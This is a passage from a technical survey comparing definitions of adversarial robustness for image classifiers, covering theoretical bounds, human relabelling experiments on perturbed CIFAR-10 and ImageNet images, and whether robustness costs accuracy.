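Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, consider the three definitions nearly equivalent in practice, because classifiers are accurate and small alterations almost never change the true label. But classifiers are not always that accurate. The best of the robust ImageNet classifiers that Reznik and colleagues examined was wrong on 20.3% of unaltered photographs and on 37.7% under attack, so its prediction-change risk could be anywhere between 17.4% and 37.7%.

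The definitions also give different results for a perfect student, one with $S=T$ everywhere. Under the error-region definition, its risk is zero at every budget and its robustness is infinite, because there is no error to reach. Its risk under the other two definitions can still be large, because it changes its answer wherever the teacher does, as in the example of two quadrants that touch at the origin.

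### Oracle, base classifier and ground truth with conditions attached

Three further definitions combine these comparisons with a requirement that the true label has not changed. The first, by Wang and colleagues, also replaces the distance. They split the oracle into a step that extracts features from the input and a simple step that assigns a label on the basis of those features. If $F(x)$ denotes the features and $d_T$ a distance between them, $x'$ is adversarial when

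$$S(x')\ne S(x),\qquad d_T\big(F(x),F(x')\big)<r,\qquad T(x')=T(x).$$

A person deciding whether a handwritten digit is a zero ignores the background pixels, so a change to only those pixels has size zero for that person, whatever its norm. Wang and colleagues cite neuroscience experiments suggesting that the brain re-represents an image in several stages and classifies it at the last one, but nobody can yet write that last stage as a function $F$.

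They add that most earlier papers omitted the third condition because those papers tacitly assumed an oracle that is continuous almost everywhere, and that for such an oracle two inputs closer than $r$ have the same label with probability 1. The claim about labels requires more than ordinary continuity, which guarantees only that almost every input has some distance within which its label stays the same. That distance varies by input and can be smaller than $r$. For example, a teacher who reports the sign of a number is continuous everywhere except at zero, yet a tenth of the numbers between −1 and 1 lie within 0.1 of a number with the opposite sign, and the third condition is needed for those.

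The choice of distance can matter even when the teacher is fixed. Döttling, Grosse and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and Metrics*, note that an unnoticeable change to a picture may be a few altered pixels, a small shift or a slight rotation, and that no single metric captures all of these. They construct a problem in which a robust model must be larger if the metric isn't known before training. In its simplest form, an input consists of three encryptions of its label, made with three very long keys, and the metric determines which one the attacker can replace. If the metric is known before training, a model with room for only one key can be robust by storing the key to a component that the attacker can't replace. If the attacker chooses the metric after training, he can pick one that exposes the component the model reads, and replace that component with an encryption of the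 opposite label. A model that stores all three keys can take a majority vote and is safe under any of these metrics, but it is three times the size. The problem is artificial, but it proves that robustness under one metric need not carry over to another.

Suggala and colleagues keep the norm and put the conditions on the labels. An alteration $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|\le r$ is adversarial if the student was right on $x$, the base classifier gives $x$ and $x+\delta$ the same label, and the student's answer on $x+\delta$ is wrong. Writing $T$ for the base classifier and $\ell$ for the 0–1 loss, the risk is

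$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\max_{\substack{\|\delta\|\le r\\ T(x+\delta)=T(x)}}\ell\big(S(x+\delta),T(x)\big)-\ell\big(S(x),T(x)\big)\Big].$$

The subtraction removes mistakes that existed before the attack, which Suggala and colleagues regard as ordinary classification errors. Diochnos and colleagues describe this definition as requiring that the student's answer on $x'$ differ from the true labels of both $x$ and $x'$. With two classes, their description is equivalent to the original definition apart from the subtracted errors, but with more classes it is not. Suppose somebody alters a picture of a cat until people see a dog, and the student answers "frog". The answer differs from both true labels, but the base classifier's label has changed, so Suggala and colleagues would not call the alteration adversarial.

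In the textbook by Petersen and Zech, the ground-truth classifier $g$ takes the values 1 and −1 for the two classes and 0 for an irrelevant input. An adversarial example to $x$ is an $x'$ within the allowed distance for which $g(x)g(x')>0$, while the student is right on $x$ and wrong on $x'$. The product is positive only if both inputs belong to the same class and neither is irrelevant, so the inequality excludes both changed labels and nonsense images. A classifier can make mistakes and still have no adversarial examples if every mistake is farther than the allowed distance from every correctly classified input of the same class. For example, a line drawing of a panda that a classifier calls a gibbon would usually be too far from any correctly classified panda to count.

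The definition in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) differs from these mainly in how it treats mistakes made before the attack. If the classifier already errs on $x$, the zero alteration counts as adversarial. The definition requires that the true label stay the same, and it disregards altered inputs outside the input domain, where nobody asks the classifier for a label. The input domain plays the same role here as the region of certainty, so somebody has to define it broadly enough to include altered photographs such as the panda.

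Definitions that compare the student's two answers have a different problem with initial mistakes. Suppose the student is wrong on $x$ and right on a neighbour $x'$. Its answer changes, so the prediction-change definition counts $x'$ as a successful attack even though the student answers it correctly. The formula of Wang and colleagues has the same consequence because it doesn't require the student to be right on $x$. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) asks whether $x$ should then count as the adversarial input relative to $x'$, but leaves the question open and keeps the usual definition.

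### One data point under every definition

The corner-squares example gives a numerical illustration of how the definitions differ. The teacher labels a point by its first coordinate (A if it is at least 0.5, B if it is at most −0.5, "uncertain" in between), and the student labels it by the sign of $x_1+x_2$. Both label the data point $(0.5,0.5)$ A, so initial correctness holds, and the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions agree about every alteration of this point. The table lists four altered inputs, with their $\ell_2$ distance from the data point and the verdict under each definition. The last column covers the oracle, base-classifier and ground-truth definitions.

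| Altered input | Distance | Teacher | Student | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region | Definitions that require an unchanged true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.05, −0.05) | 0.78 | uncertain | B | attack | attack | no attack | no attack |
| (0.5, −0.55) | 1.05 | A | B | attack | attack | attack | attack |
| (−0.5, 0.45) | 1.00 | B | B | attack | attack | no attack | no attack |
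| (−0.5, 0.55) | 1.00 | B | A | no attack | no attack | attack | no attack |

With a budget of 0.8, the attacker can push the point across the student's line, which is 0.71 away. Every input within reach on the other side has a first coordinate between −0.27 and 0.27, where the teacher is uncertain. Crossing the line therefore counts as an attack under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, but not under the error-region definition if we exclude the uncertain set, as Ma and Ying do.

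The result depends on that proviso because the error-region formula of Diochnos and colleagues assumes a teacher who labels every input. They mention altered images so confusing that people might well answer "I do not know", but their formulas have no value for that answer. If the teacher had to choose, and did so by the sign of $x_1$, then $(0.05,-0.1)$, at a distance of 0.75, would be a true A that the student labels B. The error-region definition would then count an attack at a budget of 0.8, and so would the base-classifier definition, whose base classifier also has only two answers.

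With a budget of 1.1, the attacker can reach $(0.5,-0.55)$. The teacher still labels this input A, the student labels it B, and all the definitions agree. Under the oracle definition, the attacker could already reach it with a budget of 0.8, or even 0.001. The teacher's label depends only on the first coordinate, so the natural choice of features is $F(x)=x_1$, and the distance between the two inputs in feature space is zero.

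In the last two rows of the table, the true label has changed from A to B. At $(-0.5,0.45)$ the student also answers B, which the corrupted-instance definition counts as a failure. At $(-0.5,0.55)$ the student still answers A, and only the error-region definition counts this as a mistake. The corrupted-instance definition requires the student to keep answering A.

### How far the definitions diverge

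Diochnos and colleagues measured the divergence on a problem simple enough for exact results. The inputs are strings of $n$ bits, all equally likely, and the distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ. The teacher's rule is a monotone conjunction, a list of positions that must all contain a 1 for the answer to be 1. The student learns a list of its own. If the student's list has $s$ positions and the teacher's has $t$, the average number of bits that the attacker has to flip is

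- $s/2+2^{-s}$ under prediction change;
- between $s/4$ and $s+1/2$ under corrupted instance;
- between $\min(s,t)/16$ and $\min(s,t)+1$ under error region, provided the two lists differ.

The first two definitions depend on the length of the student's list, regardless of the teacher's rule, while the third depends on the length of the student's or the teacher's list, whichever is shorter. When the student's list is long and the teacher's is short, the student therefore looks robust under the first two definitions and fragile under the third.

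A standard learning algorithm called FIND-S produces such students. It starts with a list of all positions and removes any position that contains a 0 in a training example labelled 1. The experiment used strings of 100 bits, 7,232 training examples and 500 runs for each length of the teacher's list. When that list has 20 positions, about one string in a million has the label 1. The training set almost never contains such a string, so the student usually keeps all 100 positions and has an error rate of about one in a million.

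The attacker needs about 50 flips to defeat this student under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, but only about 10 under the error-region definition. The student answers 1 only on the all-ones string, so changing its answer from 0 to 1 means turning every 0 into a 1, which takes about 50 flips. But the teacher also answers 1 on that string, so the attack ends at an input where the student is right. The attacker can cause a real mistake with about 40 fewer flips by turning only the teacher's 20 positions to all ones, which makes the true label 1 while the student still answers 0. Initial correctness holds almost perfectly here, so the definitions disagree entirely because the margin condition fails.

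The size of the gap depends on the learner. Diochnos and colleagues ran the same comparison with a second algorithm, which searches by swapping positions in and out of a list of at most eight. When the teacher's list has 20 positions or more, all three measures are about four flips. Those flips make the student output 1 while the teacher, which needs many more ones, still outputs 0, so the changed prediction is also a mistake. When the teacher's list has eight positions or fewer, both algorithms find it exactly. Error-region robustness is then infinite, while prediction-change robustness is still about four flips for a perfect student with eight positions.

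### A bound for uniform bit strings

For the same distribution, Diochnos and colleagues proved a limit that no choice of student or teacher can escape, as long as the student makes some mistakes. If its error rate is $p$ and $n$ is large, an attacker can raise the error-region risk to $q$ by flipping about

$$\sqrt n\;\frac{\Phi^{-1}(q)-\Phi^{-1}(p)}{2}$$

bits, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. To go from 1% to 50%, about $1.17\sqrt n$ flips are enough. That is 117 bits of 10,000. Twice as many raise the error to 99%.

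The proof depends on how many other strings lie within $r$ flips of the set of strings the student gets wrong. An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which sets of a given size have the fewest strings nearby, shows that the best case for the student is when its mistakes form a ball, for instance the strings with the fewest ones. The number of ones in a random string of 10,000 bits averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. If the student's mistakes are the 1% of strings with the fewest ones, they have at most 4,883 ones each. Half of all strings have at most 5,000 ones, so 117 flips are enough to turn any of them into a string the student gets wrong.

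This extreme case also shows that the bound can hold even when no harmless alteration fools the student. Suppose the teacher answers B on strings with at most 4,883 ones and A on all others, while the student always answers A, so the student is wrong on 1% of inputs. With 117 flips, the error-region risk is 50%, because the attacker can turn half of all strings into ones that the teacher labels B and the student still labels A. The prediction-change risk is zero, since the student never changes its answer. The corrupted-instance risk stays at 1%, and under the base-classifier definition there is no adversarial example.

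The $1.17\sqrt n$ figure applies only to uniformly distributed bit strings, and the theorem shows that the alterations exist, not that an attacker could find them efficiently. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the result, with worse constants, to any distribution with strong concentration of measure, meaning that nearly all the probability lies close to any set that contains half of it. For example, if the input is a string of independent components, uniform or not, an attacker has to change on the order of $\sqrt n$ of them. The paper also proves a counterpart for prediction change, provided the student does not give nearly all inputs the same label. The constant student above shows why this condition is needed.

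Photographs do not seem to satisfy the concentration theorems' assumption that probability is spread out smoothly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reduced high-resolution images to a series of smaller sizes to vary the number of pixels while keeping the content. As the number of pixels grew, each class occupied an exponentially smaller share of the input space, yet adversarial examples became easier to construct. The concentration theorems, as they stand, cannot explain this result. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in the geometry of the data or in the architecture of the networks.

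### What speaks for each definition

The prediction-change definition needs no labels, so anyone with access to the student can test it around any input. This suits software that tries to prove that a network's answer is stable near a given point. But a stable answer can still be wrong. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, object that a trivial network that always gives the same wrong answer passes the test.

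The corrupted-instance definition needs one label for each original input, which every test set already has. Gourdeau and colleagues consider it appropriate where a strong margin assumption holds, and recommend the error-region definition where much of the probability lies close to the teacher's boundary. Only the error-region definition guarantees that every adversarial example it counts is a mistake, so Diochnos and colleagues want it as the default, with the other two used to estimate it when the true label of $x'$ is unavailable.

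Wang, Webb and Rainforth call the error-region definition typically unmeasurable because altered inputs seldom come with labels, so they use the corrupted-instance definition instead. Definitions that require an unchanged true label face the same obstacle, since somebody has to check that the label is unchanged. This isn't a problem when the teacher is a program, like the virtual machine that opens PDF files, or a formula, like a conjunction. With human teachers, labeling every altered input is impractical. An attack that tries 100 alterations on each of 10,000 test images would need a million new labels.

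To reduce human labeling, one can run an ordinary corrupted-instance attack and show people only the final image for each original. This removes false alarms, in which the true label changed and the student's answer correctly changed with it. It cannot find the opposite mistake, in which the true label changes but the student's answer stays the same, because the attack searches only for images that change the student's answer.

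## How human labels behave on perturbed images

Any definition of robustness that uses the true label of an altered image assumes that people label such images consistently and can tell when an image has no label. Experiments only partly support this assumption. Some alterations within the usual perturbation budgets change what people see, and people disagree even about how to label unaltered photographs.

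### Relabelling the images that defeat a network

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, ran an ordinary corrupted-instance attack on CIFAR-10 and then asked people about the images that the network misclassified. Their best network reached 73.71% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. It failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including 632 that it got wrong even when they were unaltered.

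Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, assigned each of the 2,629 attacked images to one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. The people worked at their own pace over several days, then labelled the unaltered versions. On average, the people gave the original label for 64% of the attacked images, and each person did at least 21% worse on these than on the unaltered versions. GPT-4 gave the original label for 44%.

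If people would label the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, average human accuracy over the whole set is 90.46%. This figure is best read as an upper bound, because nobody tested that assumption and because the attack was designed to fool the network, not to find the changes that would confuse a person most. Bartoldson and colleagues also extrapolated from networks of many sizes and found that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited training data of perfect quality. The two numbers agree closely, but the extrapolation extends to about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times the computation used to train their best network.

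An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. Accepting an image on one correct answer alone, whatever the rater's confidence, would include too many lucky guesses. If an image shows nothing recognisable and four raters choose among ten classes at random, at least one chooses the original label 34% of the time, but two or more do so only 5% of the time.

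For 39% of the invalid images (about 280), most raters gave the same wrong label as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive. If the teacher is the majority vote of these raters, the network's label for a deceptive image is correct. The remaining invalid images show no clear object and roughly belong to the uncertain set.

Labeling mistakes in the dataset explain few of these cases. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the CIFAR-10 test labels with about 50 human votes per image, and the most common vote differed from the label on 0.8% of images, or about 80. Even if all of these were among the 727, they would account for only 11%.

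### Three ways to count an invalid image

The network's robust accuracy depends on what one does with the 727 images.

| Treatment of the invalid images | Calculation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 7,371 / 10,000 | 73.7% |
| Remove them from the test set | 7,371 / 9,273 | 79.5% |
| Count them as passes | 8,098 / 10,000 | 81.0% |

The first row uses the corrupted-instance definition, and the second uses the revision that Bartoldson and colleagues propose. The rows differ by almost six points, about twice the margin by which their network beat the previous record. Removing the invalid images also raises the estimate of human accuracy, from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap between the network and people stays at about 17 points. Invalid images are therefore part of the reason a perfect score is out of reach, but they don't explain why the network does worse than people.

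The third row comes closest to the error-region definition with the uncertain set left out. But it overstates robustness, because the attack stops once the network gives a wrong answer and does not check whether the image still shows its original class. A different perturbation of the same image, within the same budget, might fool the network without changing the true label. Based on these judgements, the right figure lies between 73.7% and 81.0%, leaving aside any images whose true label changed while the network's answer did not.

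Later benchmark results still count every failure. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust CIFAR-10 classifiers score between 27% and 64% at the same budget, all below the 2024 network. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the range is 26% to 64%. The number of invalid ImageNet failures is still unknown. The CIFAR-10 count can't simply be applied to ImageNet, because the altered images depend on both the photographs and the network under attack.

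Invalid images can also enter adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that, after the weaker attack used in training, looks to people like either a dog or a horse. The training procedure still labels it "horse".

### Small changes that alter what people see

Bartoldson and colleagues report that in a 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, perturbations computed from networks without robust training fooled people, but only when the viewing time was short. The experiment was an early exception to researchers' long-held assumption that people are immune to small perturbations.

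Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found a much larger effect with adversarially trained networks. They altered photographs from nine animal categories and showed each for 200 milliseconds to participants from a group of 119 people recruited online, who then chose among nine buttons. In one experiment, the perturbation only had to move the network's output away from the correct category. In another, it had to move the output towards a chosen category.

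With an $\ell_2$ budget of 30, about 90% of the answers in the first experiment no longer named the original animal. In the second, people chose the intended category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size generated with an ordinary network had almost no effect, and neither did blending in part of a real photograph of the target category. People were still less sensitive than the robust networks, needing perturbations about twice as large for the same disruption.

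A budget of 30 is small compared with the typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs, but large by the standards of robustness benchmarks. Changing every pixel value by 4/255, the most that the usual ImageNet budget allows, gives an $\ell_2$ size of only about 6. The experiment therefore shows that human labels can change at distances where random noise does not change them, but not that they change within the ImageNet benchmark's budget.

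When Gaziv and colleagues started from pure noise instead of a picture of an animal, people still chose the intended category 70% of the time, although the pictures for some categories were often unconvincing. Small perturbations can therefore move an input out of the uncertain set as well as into it. *L-WISE* (2024) uses the same technique to help people learn categories, by strengthening the evidence for the true class. In one of its pictures, the enhancement added what looks like a whole extra antelope to the foreground.

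*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) also gives anecdotal evidence for the smaller budget of 8/255. Fort was checking a published attack whose code had let perturbations grow to as much as 160/255. His own attack stayed within 8/255 and made the model label a house as a road and a sea as a mountain. When he showed the two pictures at a lecture with a short list of classes, the audience agreed with the model. Two hand-picked pictures are little evidence of how often this happens, but they are consistent with the larger count by Bartoldson and colleagues.

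Some surveys measure whether people notice a change to an image, rather than how they label it. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged whether bird photographs contained a perturbation, at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. In *SCOOTER*, participants rate how heavily modified each of 106 images looks, and the survey includes six checks for inattention. Such ratings can test a definition that requires the change to be imperceptible, but they do not supply the teacher's label, since a change that everyone notices may leave the label the same.

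### A theorem that covers human vision

The experiments fit a mathematical argument in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021). The argument applies to any classifier on the set of all possible images with $n$ by $n$ pixels and $h$ colour values per pixel. If a class contains at most half of these images, then for every $c>0$, the share of its images that keep their label under every change to $2+c\sqrt{h}\,n$ colour values is less than $2e^{-2c^2}$.

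For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, setting the share to 1% gives $c\approx1.63$ and about 634 of the 150,528 colour values. So in any such class, more than 99% of the images can be made to change label by altering at most 0.4% of their values. For ordinary 8-bit images, a second theorem in the paper gives a corresponding $\ell_2$ distance of about 6.3.

The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, as does the bound for uniform bit strings. If a sizeable part of a class were robust at distance $d$, every image within $d$ of that part would also belong to the class, and the class would contain more images than it does.

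To apply the theorem to people, Dai and Gifford imagine a person in a room with a monitor who gives each new image one label or none. A record of past answers ensures that a repeated image gets the same answer. This setup is a classifier, so the theorem applies. They assume that at least half of all possible images get no label, which is plausible because most of them look like static. The labelled images together then form a class of the size the theorem requires, and nearly all of them lie close to an unlabelled image. In the terms of the teacher-relative definition, almost all of the region of certainty lies near the uncertain set.

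The theorem is weaker than it may sound because, like the bound for bit strings, it gives every possible input equal weight, so all photographs could be among the exceptions. A "small" perturbation can also be visible. Dai and Gifford's example is a thin line drawing of a parachute, which changes few pixels but is easy to see on top of a photograph or static. They conclude that a vision system that matches people should not be robust to every small perturbation, because some of them change the label that people give. The margin condition assumes that such label changes almost never happen, so it has to be checked for the particular data and budget.

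### Disagreement between annotators

Human labels vary even on unaltered images. Guo compared two human relabellings of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They agreed on whether the original label was right for 86% of images, and put the share of wrong labels at 11.1% and 15.7%. Wrong labels are concentrated among the images that classifiers fail on. Of the images that all 66 classifiers in one comparison got wrong, 61% had a wrong label according to the first relabelling. An ImageNet version of the CIFAR-10 experiment would therefore have to relabel the unaltered photographs too, because otherwise errors already in the dataset would count as effects of the attack.

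People may not see the intended class in a generated image even before it is perturbed. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, asked five judges whether each picture from an image generator showed its intended class. In a typical condition, the majority rejected about 53 of 192 pictures before any perturbation. Only judges who had accepted the unaltered picture then voted on the altered one. This isolates the effect of the perturbation, but it excludes judges who did not see the intended class in the unaltered picture.

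Some disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated handwritten digits that lie near the boundaries between a network's classes. After excluding inattentive participants, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people for 19,943 images, about six per image. A network tuned on everyone's answers predicted them about 20 percentage points better than an untuned one. Further tuning on a single person's answers added about 5 points for that person, and it helped for 241 of the 246. Random error alone should not produce this gain.

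Wei and colleagues then tested 18 pairs of people with images intended to divide each pair, for example by getting one person to see a 3 and the other a 5. When the two people split between the intended digits, each saw the digit predicted for them 12 percentage points more often than with images not made for that pair.

### Many people as one teacher

With several annotators, somebody has to decide how their answers define $T$. Let $p_t(y\mid x)$ be the share of answers that give input $x$ the label $y$ when people view it for time $t$. One can then choose a threshold $\tau$ above one half and define

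$$T_{\tau,t}(x)=\begin{cases}y & \text{if } p_t(y\mid x)\ge\tau \text{ for some label } y,\\ \text{uncertain} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

At most one label can reach the threshold, so this function is well defined even if individual answers vary. It also makes explicit which people to ask, how long they may look, and how much agreement to require, choices that are not visible in the symbol $T$.

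An alternative is to treat each person as a separate teacher. But if two people are certain about an input and give it different labels, no student that gives a single answer can have strong robustness relative to both. One would need a separate student for each person, as in the experiments with digits, or a rule for deciding whose label counts.

Another problem is that a teacher's answers may be partly random. If a person calls the same picture a 3 on 70% of occasions and a 5 on the rest, a student with a fixed answer can match at most 70% of the responses. Disagreement between people has a similar effect. On the pictures where robust classifiers disagreed, Reznik and colleagues found that the majority vote of all ten viewers matched the individual viewers' answers only 88.1% of the time, so even a student that reproduced the vote perfectly would be marked wrong on about 12% of individual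 answers.

The record in Dai and Gifford's room keeps the first answer for each image, which makes the teacher consistent. But the label for an ambiguous image then depends on chance. To separate one person's inconsistency from disagreement between people, researchers have to show the same image to the same person more than once. Reznik and colleagues repeated 30 images per participant, but they used the repetitions to screen out careless participants.

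The effect of viewing time seems to depend on whether the perturbation was made by attacking a robust network or an ordinary one. For robust networks, Gaziv and colleagues found that the disruption hardly changed between 100 and 800 milliseconds, and people in the CIFAR-10 study mislabelled many attacked images with no time limit. For ordinary networks, the 2018 result suggests that people can label the same image differently depending on how long they look at it. In that case $T$ has to specify a viewing time, and the sensible choice depends on the use, since a driver only glances at a road sign but a radiologist can study a scan.

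The answer options also matter. Gaziv and colleagues had participants choose from nine animals, with no "none of these" option. Disruption therefore included both perturbations that made a dog look like a bird and those that just made the dog unrecognisable, although only the first kind moves the image to another definite label.

### Setting the threshold for "certain"

A higher threshold enlarges the uncertain set and makes robustness easier to achieve. The number of judges also matters, because a handful of votes only estimates the share $p_t(y\mid x)$. If 60% of people would give a picture a particular label, five randomly chosen judges produce a majority for that label 68% of the time, so a majority rule often treats a picture as certain when people are divided on it.

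Requiring unanimity errs in the other direction, because the rule becomes stricter with every judge added. If 95% of people agree on a picture's label, five judges will all choose it only 77% of the time, and ten judges only 60%. With a fixed threshold such as 80% agreement, adding judges makes the estimate more precise without changing the standard.

The CIFAR-10 study gives a rough idea of how much the rule matters. The average person failed to give the original label for 954 of the 2,629 attacked images. If one person's failure were enough to make an image invalid, the network's robust accuracy would be 7,371 out of 9,046, or 81.5%, compared with 79.5% under Bartoldson and colleagues' rule. Their rule also tests only whether raters can recover the original label. An image that two raters call a horse and two call a dog is valid if the original label was "horse", though a threshold above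 one half would put it in the uncertain set. Publishing the individual votes with the score would let readers apply their own threshold.

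## Whether robustness costs accuracy

Networks trained to resist attacks usually label unaltered images less accurately than networks trained the ordinary way. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) compared training methods on CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 8/255. Ordinary training gave 93.8% accuracy on unaltered test images and 0% under attack, while adversarial training gave 83.5% and 43.5%. On MNIST, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by almost nothing. Researchers disagree about whether the loss on harder data is unavoidable, partly because they define an attack differently. They also disagree about the data and the training methods, which can be settled with evidence.

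### A distribution that forces a choice

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue that the loss of accuracy can be inherent in the data. In their example, the label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the first feature of the input equals $y$ 95% of the time. Each of $d$ further features is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $ay$ and variance 1, where $a$ is small. One of these features alone predicts $y$ barely better than chance, but the average of all $d$ has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$ for a given $y$. With $d=10{,}000$ and $a=0.03$, the sign of the average gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

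An attacker who can change every feature by $2a=0.06$ moves the average from about 0.03 to about −0.03, or the reverse, so its sign is almost always wrong. The first feature is 1 or −1, so the same attack cannot flip its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with ordinary accuracy $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. More data would not help, because the theorem covers every classifier, including the Bayes rule.

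In the theorem, an answer on the altered input counts as correct if it matches the label of the original input. But under this distribution, when an input's weak features average −0.03, the odds are over a million to one that its label is −1, even if its first feature is 1. If the teacher is the Bayes rule, the attack has changed the true label, so a classifier that changes its answer is right.

### No trade-off when only label-preserving changes count

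Suggala and colleagues make this objection precise in theorems about the objective

$$R(S)+\lambda R_{\mathrm{adv}}(S),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

Here $R(S)$ is the student's ordinary error on the recorded labels. $R_{\mathrm{adv}}(S)$ is the adversarial risk, counting only attacks of size at most $r$ that don't change the label given by the base classifier $T$. $\lambda$ is the weight on the second term.

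Their Theorem 1 assumes that $T$ is a Bayes rule and that the learner can choose any classifier. Every minimiser of the objective is then a Bayes rule, whatever the value of $\lambda$. This is because $T$ itself has the lowest possible $R$, and its $R_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is zero because it never disagrees with itself. Any classifier that isn't a Bayes rule has a higher $R$, and its $R_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is at least zero, so its objective is higher. If $\lambda$ is positive, a minimiser must also have $R_{\mathrm{adv}}=0$, so it is both as accurate as possible and fully robust. The theorem also holds for the logistic loss, a smooth substitute for the 0–1 loss, provided the label probabilities differ from one half by at least a fixed amount.

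### The margin condition

The usual definition ignores whether the true label has changed. Theorem 2 drops the requirement $T(x+\delta)=T(x)$ from the adversarial risk, and Theorem 3 also replaces $T(x)$ with the recorded label $y$:

$$G(S)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\ell\big(S(x+\delta),y\big)-\ell\big(S(x),y\big)\Big].$$

For $\lambda=1$, the subtracted term cancels $R(S)$, and $R(S)+\lambda G(S)$ is exactly the norm-bounded loss. Under both theorems the minimisers are still Bayes rules if some Bayes rule $b$ satisfies the margin condition

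$$\mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big(\text{some }x'\text{ with }\|x'-x\|\le r\text{ has }b(x')\ne b(x)\big)=0.$$

(In Theorem 2, $b$ must be the base classifier.) Under this condition, no attack within the budget changes $b$'s output, so the argument for Theorem 1 still applies.

According to Theorem 4, the condition is also necessary when $\lambda$ is large: if no Bayes rule satisfies it, there is a $\lambda_0$ such that for every $\lambda>\lambda_0$ the minimisers are not Bayes rules. The proof compares Bayes rules with a classifier that always gives the same answer. Let $p$ be the lowest probability, over all Bayes rules, that an input lies within $r$ of a change of answer, and suppose $p>0$. On such inputs a Bayes rule is right at least half the time, and the attacker can turn each right answer into a wrong one, so every Bayes rule has an objective of at least $\lambda p/2$. An attacker cannot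 change the constant classifier's answer, so its objective is at most 1, which is lower than that of any Bayes rule when $\lambda>2/p$.

The two-squares example, where the lowest possible error is 0.3, shows that robustness can reduce accuracy but doesn't always. A classifier whose boundary lies in the middle of the empty strip between the squares is at least one unit from all the data, so it satisfies the margin condition for $r\le 1$. Suggala and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 100,000 samples from this distribution. Ordinary error stayed at 0.3 for budgets up to 1. For larger budgets, it rose when $\lambda$ was large but not when $\lambda$ was small.

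The arithmetic is short. For $r$ between 1 and 2, at least a share $(r-1)/2$ of the data lies within reach of any Bayes rule's boundary, and 70% of the answers there were right before the attack. The objective of a Bayes rule is therefore at least

$$0.3+0.35\,\lambda(r-1),$$

and the rule that switches in the middle attains this value. A constant classifier has an objective of 0.5, so it beats every Bayes rule once $\lambda(r-1)$ exceeds about 0.57. With $r=1.1$ this happens at $\lambda=5.7$, much earlier than the value of 40 that the general proof gives. With $\lambda=1$, the norm-bounded loss, it happens at $r=1.57$, and ordinary error then rises from 0.3 to 0.5.

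The margin condition requires only that some Bayes rule have a large enough margin, and that rule may differ from the teacher's. Suppose the teacher's label changes at 0.9 instead of 0. With $r=1$, minimising the norm-bounded loss still produces a student that switches at 0. The student keeps its ordinary accuracy but mislabels every input between 0 and 0.9.

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, make a similar correction for students that output probabilities. The usual loss compares the student's probabilities at $x'$ with the true label probabilities at $x$. They compare both at $x'$, so the true probabilities become the best possible answer, which they generally are not under the usual loss. When a distance metric $D$ measures the mismatch, the two losses differ by at most

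$$C=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}D\big(p(\cdot\mid x),\,p(\cdot\mid x')\big)\Big].$$

This constant is a graded version of the margin condition, and it is zero if label probabilities don't change within the budget. In a toy problem, $C$ was about 0.12, and training that pushed the usual loss below this value raised the corrected loss. But the correction, like the Bayes rule, depends on $p(\cdot\mid x')$, which the data do not determine where $\mu$ has no mass.

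Another option is to let the required robustness radius vary from input to input. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) does this and looks for the most robust classifier among those as accurate as the Bayes rule, which removes the trade-off by construction.

### A teacher who disagrees with the records

Suggala and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that the teacher's rule is a Bayes rule, since the people whose judgement defines robustness usually supply the labels too. The assumption fails if the recorded labels are biased. The first term of the objective then favours the Bayes rule for the recorded labels, the second favours the teacher's rule, and the choice between them depends on $\lambda$.

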